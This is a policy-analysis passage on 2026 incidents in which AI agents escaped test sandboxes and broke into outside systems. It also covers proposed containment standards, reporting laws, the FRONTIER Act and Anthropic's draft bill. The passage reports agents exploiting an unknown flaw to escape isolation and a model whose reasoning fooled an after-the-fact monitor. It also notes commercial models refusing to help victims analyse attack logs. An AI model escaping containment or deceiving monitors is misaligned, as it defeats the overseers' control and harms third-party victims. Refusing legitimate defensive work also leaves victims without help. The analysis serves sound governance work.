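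The harm was modest. The known losses are some private data and credentials, deleted records, and the cost of cleaning up. No power grid or hospital is known to have been targeted. But this was partly luck, since the target in the Opus 4.7 case depended on which company happened to share a fictional company's name, and nobody chose the 15 systems that installed the PyPI package.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company sets out practices it now expects of anyone who tests its unreleased models with cyber safeguards reduced. They could serve as a first draft of a containment standard:

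- Sandboxes have no internet access by default, and testers check this before every evaluation.
- Testers first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, so that they can fix any holes.
- They confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.
- They state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), since a claim about the environment may turn out to be false.
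- A monitor watches each run and stops it if the model goes out of bounds.

Such a standard would probably have prevented the cases at Anthropic and Meta, where a simple check would have revealed the open connection. It would have been less likely to stop OpenAI's agents, which used a flaw that nobody knew about. Monitoring has limits too. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Another monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

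The rules would also have to cover outside testers, including government ones. Irregular's environments were involved in five cases at two companies, so one testing firm's mistakes can spread across the industry. AISI, a government body with a good reputation, also had an incident. Governments that require more testing will create more opportunities for such accidents unless their own testers follow the same containment rules.

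### Who had to be told

The public learned of these events through a chain of voluntary disclosures. Hugging Face published first, OpenAI then recognised that its own models were responsible, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for cases of its own. If Hugging Face had not published, Anthropic might not have found its cases that summer, and the victims in those cases might never have known.

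The main American reporting law, CIRCIA, was not yet in force. It would have worked poorly here anyway, because it requires reports only from the organisation that was attacked, and two of Anthropic's victims did not know they had anything to report until Anthropic contacted them. OpenAI might have had to report the damage to its own network, but the law was written with outside attackers in mind, so the company would have had to work out whether its own software counted as one.

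California's SB 53 already required developers to report serious incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act imposed a similar duty for the most advanced models on the European market. It is unclear whether either law required the companies to report these cases, since they reported no injuries and only limited losses, and OpenAI's research model was not on any market. In their public accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic list the victims, software suppliers and outside reviewers they contacted, but no regulator. They may have told officials privately.

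Blunt Rochester (2026), a Democratic senator from Delaware, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on August 7. She asked when Meta had detected the attack and told the victim, whether it had notified any federal agency, and if so, which one and when. She also asked whether the model could have reached critical infrastructure, and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. Her letter somewhat overstates the pattern by describing all the models as having worked to get around their isolation. Only OpenAI's did, while the models from Anthropic and Meta found the connection already open. Her case for disclosure does not depend on this point, because a victim needs a warning however the model got out.

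*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) had proposed a stricter reporting law more than a year earlier, drawing on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the claims in the case, even if it hurt nobody.

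The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response to contain the harm. It could then investigate the incident, using extensive access to the model and the developer's documents, and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness it found.

The main strength of this plan is that it counts near misses, as the events at OpenAI show. If the company had filed a case claiming that agents in its sandboxes could not reach the internet, an agent would have disproved it on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A team at the company saw evidence of this within days. Under Ortega's definition, the failure of that claim would have been an incident by itself. The 24-hour limit would have mattered less than the broad definition, since OpenAI and Anthropic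 both went public within about a week of understanding what had happened.

Yet Ortega limited the proposal to publicly deployed systems, so it would have missed OpenAI's research model and probably Anthropic's tests, which the company runs before release. Ortega noted that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use, and after July that extension looks more important than the original. The definition also favors developers that make vague claims, because they will have fewer incidents to report than careful developers that make precise ones. The agency would need the power to reject a vague case, which would bring the system closer to licensing.

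### The proposal for an AI sector

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation published *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper mainly about protecting AI from attackers. The group asks the President to make AI a new critical-infrastructure sector through a national security memorandum, the kind of document that set out the current sixteen sectors in 2024.

The group defines the sector very broadly, to include developers and their models, the data centres that run them, the designers and makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Power and communications would stay in their own sectors, except for equipment built specifically for AI. A fibre-optic line between two AI data centres would therefore belong to the AI sector.

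Congress told the Department of Homeland Security in the 2021 defence bill to review the list of sectors, and CISA responded by proposing a test for new ones. As the group summarises it, the test has four criteria:

1. The sector's assets and systems share common functions that serve the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would have debilitating effects on national security, economic security, or public health or safety.
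3. Existing regulations, policies and governance do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

Two candidates have already failed the test. CISA suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology), but President Biden added neither in his 2024 memorandum. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense. They thought the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

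**Common functions.** A chip factory, a data centre and a model developer all contribute to the same service, much as a gas well and a power line do in the energy sector. But they do different work and face different dangers, and many of them already belong to the information technology, communications or manufacturing sectors. Frontier developers have much more in common. They make the same kind of product, and the summer's incidents suggest that they fail in similar ways. But there are so few of them that they might fit better as a small group within information technology than as a sector of their own.

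**Debilitating disruption.** The wider definition meets this criterion better. Banks, shops and government offices run on the big cloud companies' data centres, and Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and the large transformers that supply them can take months or years to replace. But much of this danger comes from losing cloud computing in general and would exist without AI.

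The evidence on frontier models mostly shows that people use them, not that they depend on them. The group cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week, but they could presumably do most of that work without AI. Its military examples are stronger, including AI tools that helped with targeting in Iran. The June order against Anthropic was a rough test of losing access to models. Two of the most capable models were unavailable for 18 days, and accounts of that period describe broken products and interrupted security work, not failing banks or hospitals. The test was mild because one of the models had been public for only three days and customers could switch to others. Losing every leading model at once in a few years could be far worse.

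A corrupted model may be more dangerous than an unavailable one. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Because so much other software depends on a handful of models, a successful attack of this kind could spread widely before anyone noticed.

**A gap in existing rules.** Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no authority governs AI's risks on the scale needed, and that stolen weights, poisoned training data and distillation have no parallel in other industries. The argument is convincing for frontier developers, because in August federal review of their models was voluntary and no federal rule specified how they should contain an agent. It is less convincing for the whole supply chain, because power lines, telecoms networks and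 chip exports already have regulators. The officials' objection to a space sector also applies to AI. If AI is becoming part of every sector, as the group says, a future administration could leave each sector's AI to its existing agency.

Data-centre operators would gain a lot from planning with the power and communications companies they rely on. Developers would benefit from a quick, confidential way to warn one another. Anthropic searched for break-ins after reading OpenAI's announcement and found three within days. A warning in late May might have prompted that search two months earlier. But companies can share warnings without belonging to a new critical-infrastructure sector. Anthropic and OpenAI are already members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the government already has cross-sector councils.

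The criteria therefore support different definitions of the sector. The whole supply chain most clearly meets the requirement that its loss would be debilitating, while frontier developers better fit the description of a coherent group with a gap in oversight. That gap concerns what their models might do to others, which the test does not cover. If the President designated the sector as the group proposes, the strongest reasons for including data centres and for including Anthropic or OpenAI would be largely unrelated.

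### What designation would change

Designation could give AI companies access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a government network-monitoring system, as well as the usual free threat intelligence and incident response, according to CyberScoop. Under the proposal, the new sector's lead agency would identify the most important AI companies so that officials know which to help first, and intelligence agencies would assess threats to the industry. The national risk plan sent to the President every two years would also cover AI.

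Some of this might have helped in July, mostly at Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. A lead agency could arrange in advance for victims to use less restricted models. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access only after the attack.

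The group also says the designation would bring AI companies under CIRCIA's reporting rules. That would remove some doubt about whether the law covers them, but the main duty to report would still fall on victims.

Designation would not give anyone the power to test a model, restrict who may use it, halt a training run or inspect a sandbox. The proposal partly accounts for this by calling for further measures from Congress. CISA would set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards. CISA and CAISI would also publish basic security guidance, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund better defences. These measures would make it harder to steal or sabotage a model, but they would help to contain one only if the standards also covered the places where developers and their contractors run tests.

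### Who would lead it

A new sector needs a lead agency, and CyberScoop reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants it to be CISA, though the recommendations in the group's paper call only for an AI-specific agency. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the paper with Terrence Kelly, told CyberScoop that there were other options but CISA made the most sense. CISA already manages eight sectors, and its legal mission is to coordinate across all critical-infrastructure sectors, which suits a technology that every industry uses.

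The Commerce and Treasury departments are CISA's serious rivals to oversee the proposed AI sector. Commerce tests models through CAISI and used export controls against Anthropic in June, while Treasury runs the clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicted a bureaucratic turf war. He had been through one over space, when officials struggled to agree on which agency should be responsible for it, and said that every part of the government has to accept the choice before the documents can be approved.

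The best lead agency depends on the job. CISA is a natural lead for protecting data centres and passing on warnings, since it does this for other industries. It has much less experience judging whether a model is safe to run, and it reportedly could not use Mythos Preview that spring. Two agencies already share the lead in some sectors, such as transportation, so CISA could handle companies' defences while Commerce supplied technical knowledge of the models. That would settle part of the dispute, but each agency could assume that the other was watching the test labs.

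Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data-centre operators to become critical infrastructure eventually. He doubts that copying the existing sector model would achieve much, because the sixteen sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". Hayden pointed out that the cloud computing industry has also sought a designation. If the government designated AI, it would find it harder to refuse the next industry, and CISA's depleted staff would have more sectors to cover.

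The coordination part of the plan may not require a new sector. Under ANCHOR-CI, the new partnership framework, CISA can quickly convene companies and agencies to deal with a new threat. Its director can add individual companies to existing sectors without waiting for the President or for other departments to agree on a lead. CISA could put the frontier developers into the information technology sector and bring them together with Irregular, Hugging Face and the cloud companies to discuss how agents escape. Kolasky thinks it is still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI will improve on the arrangements it replaced. Using it this way would at least let officials find out, with little effort, how much developers will voluntarily tell one another and the government. Officials would need a law from Congress to compel developers to share information or to stop a dangerous experiment.

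## July to October 2026: bills to license auditors and halt dangerous models

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to put frontier developers under federal supervision. Its lead authors, Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), had started work on it well before the break-in. They published a 269-page draft on June 4 and later split it up (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

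The act would license the outside bodies that check the largest developers and let the Commerce Secretary halt a model in an emergency. Developers would not need approval to release a model. A rival draft from Anthropic, which became public in October, would use unlicensed evaluators and put a judge in charge of any halt.

### Duties that grow with the developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to any company that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It would sort these companies into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Companies in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

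| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it deploys, and report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess it continuously |

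A safety framework sets out how a developer tests for dangerous abilities, guards its model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements, so a company could not satisfy the law with a framework that committed it to almost nothing. An auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. The company would pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

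Much of the act depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
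- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The summer's break-ins fell far below those figures, but the act sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents. A developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it reasonably believed, for example, that someone had stolen its weights or that it had lost control of a model. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

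This would fix the main defect of CIRCIA, the existing reporting law, which requires the victim to report. It would also cover models used only inside the company. The escape of OpenAI's agents would probably have counted as a loss of control, if the model was above the compute threshold. But the act does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether the 72 hours would have started in late May, when an OpenAI team saw the first signs, or in July. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify, because its models used a connection that testers had left open.

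Companies would be fined up to $1 million a day for most violations, but only $10,000 a day for failing to register. The registration fine would come to $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

Employees are often the first to know about an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the June draft protected whistleblowers but the FRONTIER Act does not. Staff could report an incident to the department in confidence, but the act would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

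### Licensed verifiers and who pays them

A very large developer's licensed verifier, called an independent verification organization (IVO), would see unredacted records, talk to staff and examine systems. It would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. An auditor might confirm that a company checked its sandboxes as promised, but an IVO would also have to judge whether those checks were good enough to stop an agent that finds an unknown flaw.

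Under the act, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This allows a model that is very useful to defenders to carry more risk than a less useful one. Two honest verifiers could judge the same hacking model differently, because there is no agreed way to weigh benefits such as patched browsers against the chance of a disaster.

If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. For lesser problems, it recommends corrections, and the company has 14 days to say how it will respond. The bill sets no explicit penalty for doing too little. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and has long promoted the idea of independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The Commerce Department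 might be able to add such powers by regulation, but the text is unclear.

A very large developer would choose its own IVO. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that competition would reward good verifiers because developers would avoid any with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer could also prefer a verifier that is fast and cheap because it checks less thoroughly.

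The act has safeguards against this. An IVO must prove that it is independent of the industry, and officials can order an extra assessment to check its findings. They must revoke its licence if models it verified lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses, perhaps even trivial ones.

Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the act makes IVOs immune from them except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. A bank that lost $2 billion in an attack by an AI model could not sue the IVO that had approved the developer's precautions.

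It is also unclear whether anyone knows how to do these audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected to OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law because the audits it proposed relied on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act lets each applicant for an IVO license propose its own methods, which Commerce must find adequate before granting the license. For hacking, applicants can build on AISI's cyber ranges and its tests on real software. But developers get a year to hire an IVO after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client, so the duty to hire one would never begin if no applicant qualified.

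### How the Secretary could halt a model

An emergency order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. It could apply to everyone or only to certain users, and the process has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
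2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
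5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison.

Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Until then, its only hearing would be before the Secretary who issued the order or an officer the Secretary picked.

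The power is also broader than its name suggests. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk. Read literally, the power covers a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe is not close. A court might apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could avoid the dispute by defining the word more clearly.

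An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of either more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

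The figures match the FRONTIER Act's, but the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. Evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

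Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His main objection to the evaluators was that nobody would license them. He predicted that they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits, as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock also found some improvements, including better access to information for auditors. He thought limiting the executive branch's powers could make sense if one did not trust a President to use them fairly, and Anthropic had good reason for that distrust after February.

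Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, was much more critical. On his reading, the department would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thought this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

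Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and must be guarded against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody does. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, published by thezvi, reprints his reply in full. Cimino compared the court's role to how the law handles urgent workplace dangers. That comparison partly supports his critics, since officials in those cases can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Cimino also conceded that Anthropic was still looking for a way to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient evaluator.

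thezvi argues that an incident like the summer's Hugging Face case would trigger nothing under Anthropic's draft, because the damage was far below $1 billion. That is probably right about halting a model but not about reporting, since according to Cimino, developers would have to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems. Depending on the exact wording, this requirement might cover OpenAI's agents but not Anthropic's own models, which did not have to break containment.

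### The June shutdown under both texts

The Commerce Department's June 12 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a useful test of the two proposals because it is the only time the government has made a developer withdraw a frontier model.

| | June export order | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None stated | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk from a listed cause, with similar damage figures |
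| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Press accounts mention none |
| State laws displaced | None | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same areas and, on Calvin's reading, state orders that suspend a model |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Secretary Lutnick could still have acted on June 12, a day after Amazon's warning. But he would have had to describe the danger, the basis for the order, what would end the order, and any fix, such as Anthropic's new classifier, that could have removed the danger. He would also have had to justify in writing any decision to skip the notice period. Congressional committees would have received the order by June 15.

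The act would not necessarily have shortened the shutdown. A provisional order issued on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, while Lutnick lifted the actual order on June 30. Anthropic could have asked him to rescind the provisional order, and he would have had 14 days to answer. Customers might not have learned much more either, because the act requires the Secretary to publish final orders and rescissions but not provisional orders.

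It is doubtful whether the bypass was a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's best evidence was that rival models, including one with open weights, could find the same software flaws. The act's definition covers only help with a weapon that "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate exception for public information does not cover information whose only other source is another AI model. The government could therefore argue that Congress did not want one dangerous model to excuse another.

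Under Anthropic's draft, Fable would very likely have stayed online. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent and, if Calvin is right, that only a halt would prevent it. A better classifier was an obvious alternative to a halt. Keeping Fable online would have been the right result if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, but if Sacks was right that it could produce a working cyber weapon, the model would have remained available while the judge considered the case.

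Either text might also have left Lutnick free to send the same letter. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule applies when that risk is all or a substantial part of the reason for an action. An action that breaks the rule is unenforceable, and the developer can go straight to court.

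The clause would not block an export order on other grounds. Lutnick could have written that a South Korean telecoms company linked to China had access to Mythos 5, and that foreign rivals might distil the model. Neither is a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. He could even have argued that the bypass was dangerous but would never cause $1 billion in damage. The clause therefore restrains officials far more when they claim the gravest danger than when they claim a smaller one.

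His letter gave no reason. A judge would have had to look beyond it for one, as Judge Lin did with the Pentagon's records in the February dispute, and Sacks's public account would have helped Anthropic. But a careful Secretary could avoid such a case by writing down a different reason. Congress could make that harder by requiring written evidence for any order that withdraws a released model, whatever its legal basis.

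Anthropic's draft is less clear on this point. CNA reports that it bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that the court process would not replace export controls. If he is right, the draft would not protect Anthropic from a repeat of what happened in June.

### A laboratory that spends but does not sell

Each of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers requires both a minimum revenue and a minimum level of spending, so a laboratory with little revenue would fall outside them however much it spent. For example, a laboratory might have trained a model above 10^26 operations, spent $12 billion on AI over 36 months and earned $30 million. Its spending would be enough for the top tier, but its revenue would be below the $50 million minimum for large developers. It would need no safety framework, auditor or IVO. If it never deployed the model, it would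 not have to publish a report on it either, and its only regular duty would be to report incidents. The Secretary could still halt its work, but might not know enough about it to see the need.

Anthropic based its draft on its June policy framework. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises the framework's rules as covering developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The laboratory spends an average of $4 billion a year, so it would qualify if just over a quarter of that counted as AI research.

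King, who supports the FRONTIER Act, identified this loophole and wants Congress to replace "and" with "or". The summer's events strengthen his case, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A laboratory inside a rich company might still be covered, because the act counts the revenue of affiliates. But its definition of an affiliate, probably because of a drafting mistake, mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a laboratory that its parent owns directly might not count as one.

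King also objects that officials could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The act treats its revenue and spending thresholds the same way. This one-way rule stops officials from extending the law to small companies without a vote in Congress, and lets them exempt ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But a dangerous model trained as efficiently as OpenAI's o1-mini could stay below the threshold and so escape the emergency power as well as the reporting duties.

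King would allow the compute threshold to rise or fall, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on official tests of dangerous abilities. President Trump's executive order already uses such a test for hacking, though its benchmark is secret.

### An office created in one line

Almost everything in the FRONTIER Act would depend on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House text creates this post in a single definition, and the Commerce Secretary would fill it without a Senate vote. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write the rules for safety frameworks, IVO licences and changes to models, and set up confidential channels for reports. The act provides no budget or special hiring powers, and its fees would cover only the cost of registration.

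The June draft gave the work to CAISI and, according to King, authorised $100 million a year for it. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. King argues that the centre can still develop measurements while other officials handle licensing and enforcement, and he asks Congress to fund it heavily. A good argument for that division is that developers may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them. But it does not solve the funding problem, since CAISI is short of money too. An understaffed office might license no IVOs for years.

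The Under Secretary would also have little influence over emergency orders. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could reject the advice. A technical assessment would be required only for a final order, and only if the department had published relevant methods. An official with a grudge against a developer would have to produce more paperwork than in June, but would still be the first to judge the evidence.

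### State laws

The FRONTIER Act would also override some state laws. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws that do not target developers.

The meaning of "new" is unclear. King describes the clause as covering new state rules, so it might not affect existing ones. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which those states had already passed. Courts would have to settle the question unless Congress rewrote the clause.

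A failed Utah bill shows how the clause would work. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents to the state within 15 days and protect children who use chatbots. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. The FRONTIER Act would block the safety plans and incident reports but allow the child protections. The whistleblower provision might also be allowed, since it is outside the three areas.

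Supporters of preemption want to spare companies dozens of conflicting rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that displacing state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The figures also cover every kind of AI law, while Trahan's office names only three state laws on catastrophic risk. New York's closely follows California's, so conflict between these laws is still a small problem.

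Opponents fear that Congress will replace good state laws with a weaker federal one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act partly meets the first two requests. The July version did not meet the third, although it would let state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers for penalties.

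Anthropic's draft would displace more state law. Calvin believes it would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. That could matter soon, because eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the company's own policy. Anthropic (2026) wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Cimino has promised to revise the wording so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut down a model.

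### Other bills and their prospects

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also dates from July 23. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep a working way to shut down their systems, including by cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off a closed model within hours. Developers would find it harder to shut down agents that have copied files or opened accounts elsewhere, and nearly impossible to shut down models whose weights have been published.

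In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent the summer negotiating a broader bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the bill could let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable care and send government auditors to test models. Government auditors would not depend on developers for money, but the department would need many more experts. The senators were also discussing a role for courts in blocking models, and limits on state laws. In September, Semafor described it as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, though the senators had not released a text. Semafor quoted Cruz as saying the bill would address biological or nuclear threats, so the bill may not fully cover hacking.

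Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 3 that would outlaw "artificial superintelligence". According to WLRN, their summary defines this partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The definition does not specify which humans or tasks. A model that finds software flaws better than most professionals might already meet part of it. A less general hacking tool could do great damage and remain legal.

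None of these proposals had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a House vote in December. Instead, on November 19 Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Utah's 15-day deadline for incident reports would presumably give way to the federal 72 hours, but any tougher state requirement for safety plans could stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

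The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators will fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to pass a law, and well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI because he thinks existing powers are enough.

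## What oversight would cost innovation and competition

Opponents of the bills argue that oversight would slow American AI and protect the leading companies. The same argument helped stop President Trump from signing his executive order in May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks phoned Trump on the morning of the ceremony, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead.

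Opponents of oversight predict that reviews would delay useful models, compliance costs would keep new developers out, and large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. They also expect that Chinese developers would catch up and that legal risk would deter security research and the publication of model weights. Other regulated industries provide some evidence on each point, but few resemble a business in which a handful of companies spend billions.

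### Delay

In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute compare approval of AI models to drug regulation. They point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after Europeans could get it, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. They cite estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, and argue that delaying a general-purpose model could do even more harm because so many industries would use it.

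The argument that regulators have an incentive to be too cautious is convincing. The public blames a regulator when an approved drug harms people, but seldom when patients die waiting for a drug to be approved. An official deciding whether an AI model can be released would have the same incentive.

The length of the delay is harder to apply to AI. Chilson and Thierer cite the 10 to 15 years a drug typically takes from discovery to registration, but most of that time is spent on laboratory work and clinical trials. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months. Even that would be ruinous for AI models, which Chilson and Thierer estimate often last only 10 to 15 months. The 30-day review in Trump's order would take up 7% to 10% of that lifespan, and the FRONTIER Act would not require any review before release.

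The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, argues instead that FDA testing turned a market full of quack remedies into one whose drugs people travel to the United States to buy. Like buyers of quack remedies, a hospital choosing an AI model can't easily check the developer's safety claims. This is a good argument for independent testing, but it does not show how long a test should take.

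The burden of a review is easier to judge against the pace of AI releases. Chilson counted six models released in one recent three-month period, or about one every 15 days. At that pace, officials would have about two models under review at any time if each review took 30 days, and about six if each took 90 days, as in the rejected draft. Individual developers release models less often. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and Fable 5 on June 9, 63 days apart. A 30-day review would have taken just under half that time, while a 90-day review of the first model would still have been running when the second was ready.

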